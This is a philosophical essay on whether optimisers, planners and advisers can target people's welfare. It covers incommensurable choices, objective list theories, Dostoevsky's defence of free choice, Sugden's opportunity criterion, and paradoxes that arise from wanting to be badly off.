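3. If the two lives had been equally good, the improved version of moving would be better than staying.
4. But it does not seem better than staying. A few books do not settle the matter.
5. So the two lives were not equally good.

The test doesn't rule out that one life is better and Ruth cannot tell which. If she was very unsure to begin with, a few books would not make her sure. Wang acknowledges that a minority of philosophers think all hard choices are like this, but sides with the majority, citing Jean-Paul Sartre's case of a student torn between joining the Free French and looking after his mother. Even if the student knew exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare, the choice would seem just as hard.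 This makes incommensurability plausible, though someone could reply that there is a fact about how to weigh the two, and the student still doesn't know it.

Wang argues that AI agents cannot recognise incommensurable options if their designers build them to optimise several objectives in the usual ways. One method combines the objectives into a weighted sum. This gives every option a number, so for any two options, one scores higher or they tie. With weights of 30% on health, 40% on friendship and 30% on knowledge, both of Ruth's lives score exactly 6.5, and a few more books would give moving the higher score. A weighted sum therefore cannot represent a choice that stays hard after a small improvement to one option.

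The other method, Pareto optimisation, discards an option if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It keeps both of Ruth's lives, but it also keeps both options in many pairs that are equally good and in many where one is clearly better. Wang describes a study that used this method to compare hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers. The method could identify policies that were worse than others in every respect. Among the rest, fewer deaths might mean longer journeys for the organs or less equal access between regions, and the researchers left the choice among them to policymakers.

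Wang's argument is convincing about an optimiser with one fixed set of weights. It applies less clearly to optimisation in general, because Wang's own suggested solution uses weighted sums. An agent would hold several permissible sets of weights and treat one option as better only if every set ranked it higher. If the sets were those of Ruth's two advisers, the agent would treat her choice as hard. It would still do so if her knowledge score for staying rose from 4 to 4.1, because the advisers would still disagree, so the solution passes the small-improvement test. But someone has to decide which weights are permissible, and if another adviser who gave knowledge a weight of only 5% were included, the agent would treat many more choices as hard.

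Wang also thinks that even an agent that could recognise hard choices would have trouble resolving them. A person can form a new preference by deliberating, coming to care more about one thing than another. Ruth might decide that she is above all a scientist. If neither life was better for her beforehand, she has not chosen against her own welfare, and her welfare gives an optimiser no reason to overrule her. Some choices that look like self-denial may be like this, perhaps including Maya's decision to give up some happiness for surgery.

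### Who writes the list

List theorists avoid the dilemma as stated by rejecting premise 2. They can say that the monk or the grass-counter is choosing badly without having to identify a hidden desire that he is failing to follow. Fletcher's version comes closer to keeping the premise because it counts only goods that engage people's attitudes, but those attitudes do not determine what is on the list.

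But the lists differ. Finnis, Fletcher and Rice all include friendship or something close to it, but only Fletcher and Rice include pleasure. *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory*, from Natural Law, Natural Rights, and American Constitutionalism, gives a list from Finnis's school that includes marriage and harmony with God. Finnis has also revised his own list and, according to *Vignettes of insight*, now treats play and beauty as parts of knowledge and of excellence in performance. An optimiser using the natural lawyers' list would give a lower welfare score to a contented atheist who never married, while one using Rice's examples would have no such reason to.

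List theories don't explain why the things on their lists are good for people, but Fletcher denies that this makes them arbitrary. He argues that hedonists cannot explain why pleasure is good for people either, and that every theory has to stop explaining somewhere. This is a fair reply to a rival philosopher, but it is less useful to an optimiser, because Fletcher has six starting points to defend instead of the hedonist's one, and would also have to defend the weights between them.

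If a person thinks an optimiser that targets her happiness or preferences has made a mistake about her, she can report how she feels or what she wants, which is evidence nobody else has. If the target is a list of goods, she can still supply facts about her life, but she has no special authority on whether marriage belongs on the list or how much knowledge should count. Sen declined to fix a single list and thought that public discussion should settle the weights. This makes the target accountable to the public, but Ruth's neighbours could still decide how much her friendships count towards her welfare.

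If the optimiser lets Ruth set the weights herself, she gets that authority back, but every close case then depends on her preferences, and she could set the weights carelessly or out of self-loathing. The list view gives an optimiser a reason to stop the boy with the gun whatever he wants, but for choices like Ruth's it moves the dilemma from what she chooses to who sets the weights.

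## The view that being free to choose matters more than choosing well

Suppose Ruth's advisers finally agree on the weights, and staying at home scores higher. She might move to the research station anyway, because she would rather make her own mistake than follow someone else's calculation. Some people think her freedom to do this matters more than how her life turns out. Unlike defenders of consumer sovereignty, they can admit that she chose badly. They reject premise 1 of the dilemma because they think one can serve people well by leaving them free to choose, without measuring how good their choices are.

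The most famous defence of this view comes from the Underground Man, the name critics give to the bitter former civil servant in Dostoevsky's novella *Notes from the Underground* (1864). He is arguing with the Russian radicals of his day, above all Nikolai Chernyshevsky.

### Chernyshevsky's rational egoism

In *The Anthropological Principle in Philosophy* (1860), Chernyshevsky claims that people always do whatever gives them the most pleasure. A man who spends weeks at a sick friend's bedside gives up his time and freedom, but he would feel worse if he ignored his feeling of friendship. On this account, a daughter who nurses her father makes no sacrifice, because she is satisfying her strongest need.

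Chernyshevsky thinks some actions are better than others. He calls lasting sources of pleasure useful, and reserves the word "good" for the most lasting ones. A bad man has therefore miscalculated, like someone who "pays thousands of rubles for things that are worth kopeks". Whole classes can make the same mistake. Manufacturers favour tariffs that keep out foreign goods, but Chernyshevsky thinks such tariffs keep a country poor and leave its manufacturers less rich than they would be under free trade.

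If Chernyshevsky is right, people choose against their own welfare only because they misunderstand it, and education should correct the mistake. His novel *What Is to Be Done?* portrays some people who already understand their interests. Farrell (2023) recounts in *Fyodor Dostoevsky and the Ungrateful Biped* that its heroes rescue women from forced marriages while insisting that they act only from self-interest. One of them says that being honourable just means calculating carefully. The heroine dreams of a happy future symbolised by the Crystal Palace, the glass and iron hall built in London for the Great Exhibition of 1851.

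### The Underground Man's argument

In chapters 7 and 8 of part 1, the Underground Man imagines that the radicals have finished their science. They have tabulated all human actions, like logarithms, and can tell each person what is best for him. He thinks people would then be no better than piano keys, which sound whenever a law of nature presses them. His argument against the table goes roughly like this:

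1. The table lists things such as prosperity, wealth, freedom and peace, and shows a person how to get the most of them.
2. It omits something that people value more than any of these, which is to choose independently, whatever they choose.
3. A person who simply does what the table recommends is not choosing independently.
4. So he may act against the table, knowing that it will harm him, to prove that he is not a piano key.
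5. If the scientists add independent choice to the table and work out a new recommendation, he can defy that too.
6. So no table can include everything that is good for him.

The fifth step is a neater version of what he says. He imagines the scientists calculating even his defiance, and replies that a man would then go mad on purpose to be rid of reason. He thinks going mad would be worth it, because such a choice preserves our personality and individuality, which he considers the most precious things we have.

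Chernyshevsky could answer that a man who defies the table must enjoy defying it more than anything else he could do. This would save the claim that people always do what pleases them most, but he would have to give up much of the rest of his theory, because education will not reliably make people good if a well-informed man can get his greatest pleasure from smashing things out of spite.

### The narrator and his author

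Dostoevsky says in a note at the start of the novel that the Underground Man, its narrator, is imaginary but that such people must exist in Russian society. Scanlan, in *The Case against Rational Egoism in Dostoevsky's Notes from Underground*, asks how far this repellent man speaks for Dostoevsky. He contrasts his approach with that of Joseph Frank, Dostoevsky's biographer, who reads the novel as satire. In Frank's view, the Underground Man accepts the radicals' premises, including their denial of free will, but cannot live with their consequences. Frank therefore sees his rebellion as emotional and thinks Dostoevsky is showing readers where the premises lead.

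Scanlan finds a more reasoned case in the novel. The Atlas Society's *Dostoevsky, Nietzsche, and Ayn Rand's Moral Triad* (1999) quotes his suggestion that Dostoevsky wanted to portray a real egoist, unlike Chernyshevsky's "sham egoists with their contrived goodness". On this reading, the narrator raises serious doubts about whether the radicals know people's true interests and whether those interests are in harmony.

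Neither reading implies that Dostoevsky favoured acting on whim. According to the Atlas Society, he thought that real freedom meant mastering oneself, and that its highest form was to share everything one had and serve everyone. Farrell adds that Dostoevsky wanted this sacrifice to be conscious and completely unforced, and that he complained to his brother about censors who had removed a passage on the need for faith and Christ. So he seems to have thought that the best life has to be freely chosen, which does not mean that any freely chosen life is good enough.

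Part 2 of the novel, set twenty years earlier, gives another reason for caution. The narrator forces his way into a dinner with old schoolfellows who dislike him, then paces in front of them for three hours to prove he can do without them. Later he drives away Liza, a prostitute who offers him a chance of happiness. Young argues in *Russian thought lecture 5* that these acts show how unfree he is, because he has trapped himself in a pattern of always having to act against his own interest. Martinsen (2013) explains the pattern psychologically in *Ingratitude and the Underground*. When someone is kind to him, the narrator feels grateful, then ashamed of being vulnerable, and punishes either himself or the other person.

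The argument relies on the claim that acting independently is worth more to a person than what he gives up for it. The man who makes the argument is unhappy, so his own life is poor evidence for that claim, though the argument could still be sound.

### What a defiant person proves

Defying a recommendation does not show that it was wrong. If a smoker lights a cigarette to annoy his doctor, the doctor may still be right that smoking harms him. The Underground Man's argument works only if defiance is itself good for the person, and good enough to change which option is best.

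Suppose a cafeteria customer, Pavel, would get 10 units of welfare from fruit and 6 from cake, plus another 5 whenever he eats something other than what the director recommends.

| What the director recommends | Pavel eats fruit | Pavel eats cake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 6 |
| Fruit | 10 | 11 |
| Cake | 15 | 6 |

If the director recommends either fruit or cake to Pavel, the other becomes better for him. So she cannot tell him which food is best without making her statement false. But whatever she does, one food is still best for him, and she can compare how well he would fare in each case, so his welfare is still a definite target. She could say nothing, or she could recommend cake so that he eats the fruit.

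The second trick would infuriate the Underground Man, and it reveals a weakness in his idea of independence, because a person who always does the opposite of what he is told is as easy to steer as one who always obeys. If Pavel found out what the director was doing, he might reasonably deny that he had gained the extra 5 units, since he had not really acted independently. The director would then have to leave him alone, but her reason could still be his welfare.

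The argument depends on how much Pavel gains from defiance. If he gained only 3 units, fruit would be better for him even after the director recommended it, because fruit is otherwise 4 units better for him than cake.

*Dostoevsky on deciding what to do* (2013) argues that defiance can go on the list of things that are good for a person, contrary to what the Underground Man says, but that it cannot sensibly be the result of the calculation. Someone told to "defy this instruction" could comply only by defying it, so they would have no idea what to do. Adding more instructions does not help. If the result were "eat healthily, move to another city and defy this result", the person could defy it by staying where they were. But the calculation would already have allowed for this and dropped the move, and the same reasoning would then remove the healthy eating, leaving only the instruction to defy.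 The blog concludes that including defiance on the list serves no purpose. That seems right if the list is used only to produce recommendations for Pavel, but the director can also use it to decide whether to recommend anything.

Rational egoism includes the claim that people necessarily pursue what they believe to be in their own interest, so a single person who knowingly does the opposite is enough to refute it. But a planner needs to know how common such people are. If only one customer in a thousand resembles Pavel, good advice could still help the other 999.

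The Underground Man says that people everywhere have preferred to act as they chose, and he points to the bloodshed of history. But people also fight wars out of fear, greed and miscalculation. Dostoevsky had better evidence from his four years in a Siberian prison camp. Young explains that he saw convicts would do anything to assert their freedom, even if it led to punishment. Convicts have lost nearly all their freedom, however, and people who have plenty may feel less need to assert it. If so, defiance would be rare in an ordinary cafeteria and more common in a society that planned every meal.

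### Mill on individuality

John Stuart Mill defends free choice in *On Liberty* (1859). He thinks people develop judgement and self-control only by making choices, much as they develop muscles only by using them. People also differ, so a way of life that suits one person may stifle another. And when people try different ways of living, others can see which ones work.

On these arguments, free choice is valuable because of its results. They would give an optimiser less reason to leave Ruth alone if it could predict exactly which life would suit her and could train her judgement in some other way. But Mill also says that a person's own way of arranging his life is the best because it is his own, not because it is best in itself. This is closer to the Underground Man's view, since it seems to give a choice some value whatever its results.

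Mill differs from him about what makes a choice one's own. Mill wants people to observe, reason and decide, and someone who thinks about her doctor's advice before following it does all three, unlike Pavel, who rejects a recommendation simply because it is one. Mill's version is more plausible because it explains why independence is worth having without implying that good advice takes it away.

Mill also allows some interference. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and still wants to cross, the official should normally only warn him. So the man with the cherry allergy has no complaint against someone who snatches away his pie, but the daughter is entitled to give up her career because she does so knowingly.

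### Sugden's opportunity criterion

Robert Sugden's opportunity criterion turns the idea that choice matters into a standard economists can apply. As Thoma (2020) explains in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, a person counts as better off under this criterion whenever she gets a set of options that contains everything in her old set and something more. The criterion ranks only the sets, not the options she could choose from them.

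Suppose the office worker has $10 a week to spend on snacks, and apples cost $1 and Mars bars $2. If the price of a Mars bar falls to $1, she can still afford every combination she could before, plus some new ones, so her position has improved. An economist can conclude this from the worker's budget and the prices alone.

Sugden's criterion therefore works even when people's preferences are incoherent. The worker may want an apple at two o'clock and a Mars bar at four, but if the form offers both, she can have whichever she wants when she fills it in. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion cannot rank the two snacks if her choice between them varies with the time of day. Sugden's avoids this problem because it never refers to her choices.

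Sugden's reasons are political as well as technical. He belongs to the social contract tradition, which holds that rules and institutions must be justifiable to each citizen. He thinks economists should address their recommendations to citizens, not to a planner who manages their welfare. An economist can tell the worker that cheaper snacks are in her interest without deciding which of her preferences is the real one, because having more options helps her get whatever she might come to want.

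But the criterion leaves many policies unranked. Suppose a government taxes chocolate and subsidises fruit, so that a Mars bar costs $4 and an apple 50 cents. The worker can now buy twenty apples instead of ten, but only two Mars bars instead of five. Neither set of options contains the other, so the criterion does not determine whether the policy is good for her. Nor does it determine how a cafeteria director should arrange the counter, since every arrangement offers the same food.

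In *The view from Manywhere*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) propose a criterion of self-determination as one way to extend Sugden's criterion. Under their criterion, which could be applied to the counter, one situation is better than another if people are aware of more of the contexts in which they could face a choice. For example, a note on a form could inform the worker that people tend to tick "apple" after lunch and "Mars bar" in the late afternoon. She would have the same snacks to choose from, but she could consider her choice from both points of view.

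This seems an improvement in the case of the disease that threatens 600 people, because someone who saw both descriptions of the programmes would realise that they were the same. It is less clear how far to take it. Someone could choose a snack in countless contexts, and whoever decides which ones to mention has some influence over what she picks. Knowing about them also may not make the decision any easier for her.

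### Whether economists need to stop ranking options

Thoma doubts that Sugden has shown the need for such a radical change. She accepts his case against attributing a complete set of hidden preferences to people. But people also have more basic desires, such as for health or pleasure, and an economist can ask which option satisfies those desires better overall. Sometimes the desires will be too imprecise to give an answer. The worker's choices might then vary without any of them being a mistake, and Bernheim and Rangel would be right to leave her two snacks unranked.

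Thoma concludes, rightly it seems, that Sugden's criticism of preference purification is not enough to justify giving up on ranking options. If a worker's choices between an apple and a Mars bar are inconsistent, an economist can still say that either would be better for her than a snack she never chooses. But someone could accept Sugden's argument from the social contract even if everyone's preferences were coherent, on the ground that it is not an economist's job to judge what people do with their options.

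Thoma also notes a difficulty for her own position, which lets an economist overrule people who choose the wrong means to their own ends. If we defer to people who are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, it is not obvious why we should stop deferring when they are wrong about how to achieve their ends.

### When more options make things worse

Sugden's opportunity criterion has implausible implications for people who choose badly. The boy who wants to get back at his mother has more options if he gets a gun, and a smoker who has asked a friend to keep his cigarettes has more options if the friend returns them. The criterion counts both changes as improvements.

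A defender could reply that the smoker also wants the option of restricting his own later choices. A shop that starts selling boxes with a time lock gives him a new option in the morning, which is an improvement by this criterion. But once he has locked up his cigarettes, he has fewer options that evening than he would have had otherwise. Whether the box gives him more options therefore depends on when we count them, and the criterion doesn't specify a time.

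Mill can answer some of these cases by saying that people learn from their mistakes. That is reasonable for someone who wastes a month's wages on a silly purchase, but not for the boy, who may die before he can learn from his mistake.

Sugden can say that his criterion was meant as a basis for recommending rules to people who want different things, not as a measure of how well their lives go. This makes the examples less damaging, but it means the criterion cannot replace a theory of welfare for someone deciding whether to take the gun away.

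### A limit on optimising, or one more good

The view that free choice matters more than choosing well can take two forms. In one, free choice limits what an optimiser may do but does not change its goal. Maya's adviser could believe that Maya would be better off in the quieter specialty and still refuse to hide the application form for surgery, because the decision is hers. The limit still applies when breaking it would produce more welfare, or even more freedom.

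A government that accepted this limit could try to do without a target by providing options and letting its citizens choose among them, but it can't provide every option. If it can afford a library or a swimming pool but not both, it needs some way to judge which one's options matter more. Premise 1 therefore still applies, at least to anyone with a limited budget.

In the other form, free choice is one of the things that make a life go well. Rice includes autonomy among his examples of objective goods, and Mill, in a chapter title, calls individuality one of the elements of well-being. An optimiser can then add free choice to its target, but it can also trade some of it away, because enough extra health would justify some loss of freedom. It could even restrict freedom now to preserve more of it later, for example by taking the gun from the boy so that he can make his own choices for another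 sixty years. Most people would welcome that, but they might be less happy with a smoking ban justified in the same way.

An optimiser that valued free choice above everything else, as the Underground Man does, would have an even stronger reason to take the gun.

### Measuring what choosing is worth

An optimiser has to know what free choice is worth to people to weigh it against other goods. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, show that choices alone cannot provide this information. They use an example from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin in which a woman called Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She wants all of it, but would feel guilty about leaving her friend with nothing, so she always splits it equally. She would most like someone else to give her the whole sum without asking her.

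Suppose the whole sum is worth 10 to Norma, half is worth 5, and the guilt of taking everything subtracts 7.

| | Norma decides | Someone else decides |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5 | 5 |
| Norma gets everything | 3 | 10 |

A planner who saw her choose the equal split would conclude that he should impose it. She would then get 5, when he could have given her 10. It would not help to ask her whether she wants to hand the decision to someone who will certainly give her everything. She would still feel responsible for the outcome, so she would say no and split the money herself.

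The same problem arises for anyone who cares about the act of choosing. Let U(X, x) be a person's welfare when she picks option x from a set of options X, and add some amount W that depends only on the set:

U′(X, x) = U(X, x) + W(X)

W might be the pleasure of being free to choose, or the burden of having to. It is the same whichever option she picks from X, so her choices would be identical whether W was large or small, positive or negative. Asking her to choose between two sets doesn't reveal W either, because she is then choosing from a larger set that includes both. Bernheim and colleagues point out that nobody can choose to have no autonomy, because that choice would itself exercise autonomy. If the Underground Man is right about what people value most, economists cannot measure it from people's choices.

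Bernheim and colleagues suggest combining choices with reports of feelings. In an online experiment, participants divided small sums with a partner. One choice was between keeping $2 while the partner got 50 cents and keeping $4 while the partner got nothing. In other rounds, a computer picked the division. Participants rated how much guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction they felt, or would feel, from each outcome. The researchers estimated from the choices how much weight people gave each feeling, then applied those weights to the outcomes the computer had picked.

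By this measure, participants were better off with a division when the computer picked it without revealing the alternative than when they picked it themselves. The difference was greater for less equal divisions. So a planner who relied on people's choices would overestimate how much they gained from an equal division, and could even conclude that they would rather receive the more equal of two divisions when they would rather receive the other. Just knowing about an alternative that would have paid them more also made participants worse off. This is awkward for the opportunity criterion, because it suggests that an extra option can harm people who have made no mistake.

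The experiment concerned a few dollars and a decision that affected someone else, so it doesn't show that people dislike choosing in general. In separate surveys, Bernheim and colleagues asked about reminders to deal with important decisions and larger penalties for withdrawing retirement savings early. People expected to benefit more from these measures if taking part was voluntary. Choosing may therefore burden people when it makes them feel guilty but benefit them when it concerns their own affairs, and an optimiser would have to find out which applies in each case.

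The method also assumes that people ultimately care only about their own mental states. Bernheim and colleagues acknowledge that this is contentious and mention Nozick's experience machine. If the assumption is correct, only the feeling of having chosen matters. A cafeteria that made all its customers take the same lunch while persuading them that they were choosing freely would do them no harm. The Underground Man would object, because he wants to make the choice himself, not just feel that he has.

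## Whether wanting to be badly off makes welfare contradictory

The Underground Man harms himself to prove that he is free, but a person full of guilt or self-loathing might want to be badly off for its own sake. If welfare is getting what one really wants, this desire could produce a contradiction, because someone who wants a bad life and gets one would be both badly off and well off.

### The paradox of desire

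In *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, Skow (2009) works through the problem for a theory that counts people's actual desires. On this theory, a person's welfare at any moment is the total strength of his satisfied desires minus the total strength of his frustrated ones. Suppose that a man, Leo, wants a cold beer, some salty peanuts and warm weather. He gets very little of this, so these desires contribute −6 to his welfare. He also has a desire of strength 10 to have negative welfare.

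| Suppose Leo's desire to be badly off is | Other desires | Desire to be badly off | Welfare | Then the desire is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | −6 | +10 | +4 | Frustrated |
| Frustrated | −6 | −10 | −16 | Satisfied |

Each supposition leads to its opposite, so Leo is badly off if and only if he is not.

Wanting to be badly off does not always have this effect. Write F for the net score of Leo's other desires and s for the strength of his desire to be badly off. If that desire is satisfied, his welfare is F + s, which is negative only if F is below −s. If it is frustrated, his welfare is F − s, which is zero or more only if F is at least s. So the contradiction arises exactly when

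−s ≤ F < s

If the rest of Leo's life were going terribly, with F at −30, his welfare would be −20 and he would have his wish without any contradiction. Heathwood describes a guilty man who takes an arduous, boring job to punish himself. He is badly off, so getting his wish must benefit him less than the job harms him. The paradox arises only if someone's wish to be badly off is so strong that satisfying it would stop them being badly off.

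### Denying that anyone can have the desire

Heathwood replies that similar puzzles arise whatever welfare is. If someone's only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied, that desire is satisfied if and only if it is not. Hedonists have to explain this paradox as much as anyone does. They could say that nobody can have such a desire, however sincerely he claims to. A preference theorist could then say the same about Leo's desire.

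Skow makes the best case he can for this reply. On one account of desire, wanting something means being disposed to bring about some possible situations and not others, so every desire must divide possible situations into those that satisfy it and those that do not. If the preference theory is true, Leo's wish to be badly off cannot divide them consistently. He may take every chance to make himself worse off, but on this argument he must really want something else, perhaps that none of his ordinary desires be satisfied.

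Skow thinks this reply has an unacceptable implication. Suppose Leo is eating peanuts, which he wants with a strength of 20, and his only other desire is to be badly off. His welfare is 10, and there is no contradiction. As he fills up, his desire for peanuts weakens. Once its strength falls below 10, according to the reply, he can no longer want to be badly off, although he would insist that only his appetite had changed.

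A similar puzzle arises between two people. Suppose Alan wants only that Beth be well off, and Beth wants only that Alan be badly off. If Alan is well off, he has what he wants, so Beth is well off. But then Beth has what she wants, so Alan is badly off. Similar reasoning shows that if Alan is badly off, he is well off. A preference theorist who denies that Leo's desire is possible would also have to deny that two people could have these desires.

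Bradley (2006), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, adds that Leo's wish to be badly off differs from the wish to have no desires satisfied. The second wish is paradoxical on any theory, but Leo's is paradoxical only if welfare depends on getting what one wants. So the preference theorist would have to tell a man full of self-loathing that he is wrong about what he wants, with only the theory as evidence.

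Narrower restrictions do not work much better. A theorist could ignore desires about one's other desires, but this would exclude a smoker's wish to stop craving cigarettes, and she seems better off if that wish comes true. Ignoring only desires about one's whole life would still allow contradictions. Bradley imagines someone who lives for two days. On Tuesday he wants only that Wednesday not go well for him, and on Wednesday he wants only that Tuesday went well. If Tuesday goes well, his Tuesday desire is satisfied, so Wednesday does not go well. His Wednesday desire must then be frustrated, which means that Tuesday did not go well.

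### Correcting the desire

Many preference theorists count only the desires a person would have if he were informed and thinking clearly. Skow accepts that the paradox might not arise on this view, because Leo might then lose his wish to be badly off. This is plausible if Leo hates himself because he falsely believes, for example, that he caused an accident.

It is less plausible for Bradley's example of Jeff, who has done some very bad things and has a strong but intermittent sense of justice. Clear thinking might make Jeff want to be badly off. One could answer that he wants this only for the sake of justice, but the theory counts only what people want for its own sake. Bradley points out that Jeff's desire for justice then causes the same problem. If his suffering satisfies that desire, it could make him well off, and then justice would not have been done.

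A theorist could exclude Jeff's desire as unworthy. But the theorist would then need an account of which desires are worthy, and many people would think better of Jeff for having this one.

### Desires that are partly satisfied

Skow's own solution is to drop the assumption that a desire is either satisfied or not. If someone wants to run a marathon in three hours and finishes in 3:01, Skow suspects that she has partly satisfied her desire. On his revised theory, each desire's contribution to welfare is its strength multiplied by the degree to which it is satisfied, from −1 (completely frustrated) to 1 (completely satisfied).

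Let W be Leo's welfare, and suppose that it can range from −M to M. In the simplest version, his desire to be badly off is completely satisfied at −M and completely frustrated at M, and it changes at a steady rate in between. At any level of welfare, then, it is satisfied to degree −W/M, and

W = −6 + 10 × (−W/M)

Solving for W gives

W = −6M/(M + 10)

If M is 20, Leo's welfare is −4 and his desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree 0.2. These figures are consistent, since −6 + (10 × 0.2) = −4. Partly satisfying his desire raises Leo's welfare, but not enough to make him well off.

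The solution does not require a steady rate, or any limit on how good or bad a life can be. As we suppose higher levels of welfare for Leo, the total we calculate from his desires falls smoothly from 4 to −16, so at some point the supposed level and the calculated total must be equal.

The contradiction disappears, but Leo's exact level of welfare depends on assumptions that are hard to check. If M is 50 instead of 20, his welfare is −5. If his desire contributes nothing when his welfare is exactly zero, we can still conclude that he is badly off, and no worse off than −6. But Skow has no general theory of how the degrees work, or of how slow a marathon must be before it counts against the runner's welfare.

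Skow also has to deny that anyone can have a desire with a sharp cut-off, one that is completely satisfied at any negative level of welfare and not at all satisfied at any other level. Leo might protest that he has exactly this desire. Skow doubts that people can tell by reflection how their desires would be satisfied, partly because a desire can be satisfied without the person feeling satisfied. Denying such desires is more credible than denying that Leo wants to be badly off, since few people have any opinion about whether their desires have sharp cut-offs.

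A person who wants only to be *well* off raises the opposite problem, because the original theory is consistent but doesn't determine her welfare. If her desire has a strength of 10, her welfare could be 10, because the desire would then be satisfied, or −10, because it would then be frustrated. Skow leaves open whether his revision would settle on one answer and suggests that there may be no fact about how well off she is, but an optimiser would still need a figure for her.

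### Valuing fewer than ten things

Another way to avoid the contradiction is to base welfare on what people judge to be good for them. Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, explains how this works in Dale Dorsey's theory, which counts only coherent judgements. For the contradiction to arise in this theory, Leo would have to judge that it is good for him that his life goes badly for him. That judgement is incoherent, so the theorist can leave it out and use only his other judgements.

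Davies then presents a new paradox. Over his life, a man called Pythagoras makes many judgements about what is good for him. Exactly nine of them are satisfied, and overall his welfare is neutral. But he also judges that it would be good for him if fewer than ten of his judgements were satisfied. If this last judgement is satisfied, the total is ten, which means it is not satisfied. If it is not satisfied, the total is nine, which means it is satisfied. So nothing determines whether his life went slightly well or slightly badly.

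Requiring a person's judgements to be coherent does not solve the problem. Dorsey imagines a woman who thinks eating food from Julia Child's recipes is good for her and eating French food is bad for her. The recipes are French, so she has to give up one of the judgements. Davies thinks Pythagoras is more like a customer who values two cakes and can afford only one. This judgement could have been satisfied too if just eight of his other judgements had been. So Pythagoras can say he was unlucky rather than mistaken about what he values.

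More information may not help either. Perhaps Pythagoras began avoiding the number ten because he thought it unlucky, then came to value avoiding it for its own sake. Learning that ten is harmless would no longer change his mind. A theorist could exclude any values that a person cannot in fact satisfy together, but Davies thinks this would make hard choices too easy, because someone who became a chef while still valuing a career as an accountant would then have lost nothing that mattered to her welfare.

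Skow's method might work for Pythagoras. If Pythagoras's last judgement were half satisfied, the total would be nine and a half. This is midway between nine, which would satisfy the judgement completely, and ten, which would not satisfy it at all. But "fewer than ten" sounds like a sharp cut-off, and it is unclear what it would mean for such a judgement to be half satisfied.

### Why hedonists avoid the paradox

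On a plain hedonic theory, wanting to be badly off does not make welfare contradictory, because the desire has no direct effect on welfare. If Leo takes pleasure in thinking that his life is going badly, a hedonist adds that pleasure to the total whether or not the thought is true. With 15 units of pain and 10 of pleasure, Leo's welfare is −5 and he is right that his life is going badly. If the pleasure were 20 units instead, his welfare would be 5 and he would be wrong.

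The paradox returns if a pleasure counts for more when the thought behind it is true. The philosopher Fred Feldman described a version of hedonism that gives more weight to pleasures taken in things that are true, which helps to explain why life in an experience machine would be worse than it feels. Bradley supposes that such pleasures count double. If Leo's life is going badly, his 10 units of pleasure become 20, which raises his welfare to 5, so his life is not going badly. If his life is not going badly, his pleasure counts as only 10, which lowers his welfare to −5, so his life is going badly. Hedonists can therefore avoid the contradiction, but only by keeping plain hedonism, which the experience machine makes hard to accept.

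Objective list theorists also avoid the original paradox, because on their view getting what one wants does not by itself make anyone better off. A list containing only health, friendship and pleasure creates no paradox. But Rice and Fletcher both list achievement, and Bradley shows that this can create one. A man might make it his project to have a bad life. If completing the project would benefit him enough to make his life good, he would complete it if and only if he did not. Listing true belief creates a similar paradox for someone who believes that his life is going badly. A list theorist could reply that only worthwhile projects count as achievements. This reply is easier for her than for a preference theorist, since she already claims to know which things are worth having.

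### Advising someone who wants to be badly off

Suppose an adviser can help Leo find a job he would enjoy. She does not need to know his exact welfare to see that this is better for him. On the simplest version of Skow's solution, his welfare is

W = F × M/(M + 10)

With M at 20, his welfare is always two-thirds of F, the score of his other desires. So whatever raises F also raises his welfare, and the adviser can rank his options as if he had no desire to be badly off. This also holds for any smooth curve, as long as the strength of the desire does not depend on which option she picks.

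If she rejects partial satisfaction, she can still set bounds on Leo's welfare. His other desires score −6, and his desire to be badly off adds or subtracts at most 10, so his welfare is between −16 and 4. An option that raised the score of his other desires to 15 would give him a welfare of at least 5, so it would be better for him whatever the solution to the paradox.

Comparing people is more difficult. Suppose a planner can raise either the score of Leo's other desires by 6 or the score of Nina's desires by 5. Leo's wish to be badly off would reduce his gain to 4, while Nina, who has no such wish, would gain the full 5. A planner trying to produce the most welfare would therefore help Nina, and it seems unfair that Leo would lose out because he hates himself. The planner could leave his self-hatred out of the sum, much as Harsanyi left out spite, but she would then be overruling Leo about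 what counts.

People's desires about each other can also form loops, as Alan's and Beth's do. *Dworkin's Paradox* (2012) models an official who divides a fixed amount of welfare among people with different opinions about how to divide it. Each person's welfare depends on how closely the division matches her opinion. The model reaches a self-consistent division as long as everyone's welfare remains public knowledge. It also assumes that the official always knows people's true opinions, which no real government does.

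How often an adviser meets someone like Leo depends on what self-destructive people want. The boy with the gun wants to hurt his mother, and the smoker wants a cigarette, rather than a bad life. Depression may provide more realistic cases, such as Jane, a fictional woman in Mariqueo-Russell's *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being* (2023), who refuses an effective treatment because she thinks nothing is worth doing. Jane may want to stay badly off, but Mariqueo-Russell thinks that depression far more often produces particular self-destructive desires that get in the way of stronger ones. Those particular desires do not create a paradox. Interviews could help to show how common the desire to be badly off is, for example by asking people who say they deserve to suffer whether they want a bad life or only a particular punishment.

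### Self-sacrifice

A person can also choose to be worse off without wanting to be. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argues that such a choice is impossible on theories that equate a person's good with what he most wants to do once he has complete information. The argument also covers sacrifices made from duty, because Overvold counts any motive as a want.

In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) discusses Overvold's example of a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. He kills himself, making it look like an accident, so that his life insurance will pay the fees. Heathwood agrees that this is clearly a sacrifice, and that a theory that equates the best life for a person with the one they prefer cannot explain why.

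His solution is to add up the desires satisfied and frustrated *within* each life, giving no special weight to what the father wants when he decides. In an example with invented figures, the father's short life contains 15 units of satisfaction, mostly from his sons' success, and 5 of frustration. His long life contains 100 units of satisfaction from everything else and 30 of frustration from guilt about his sons. The long life is better for him, with a net total of 70 units against 10, and the father can know this and still choose the short one.

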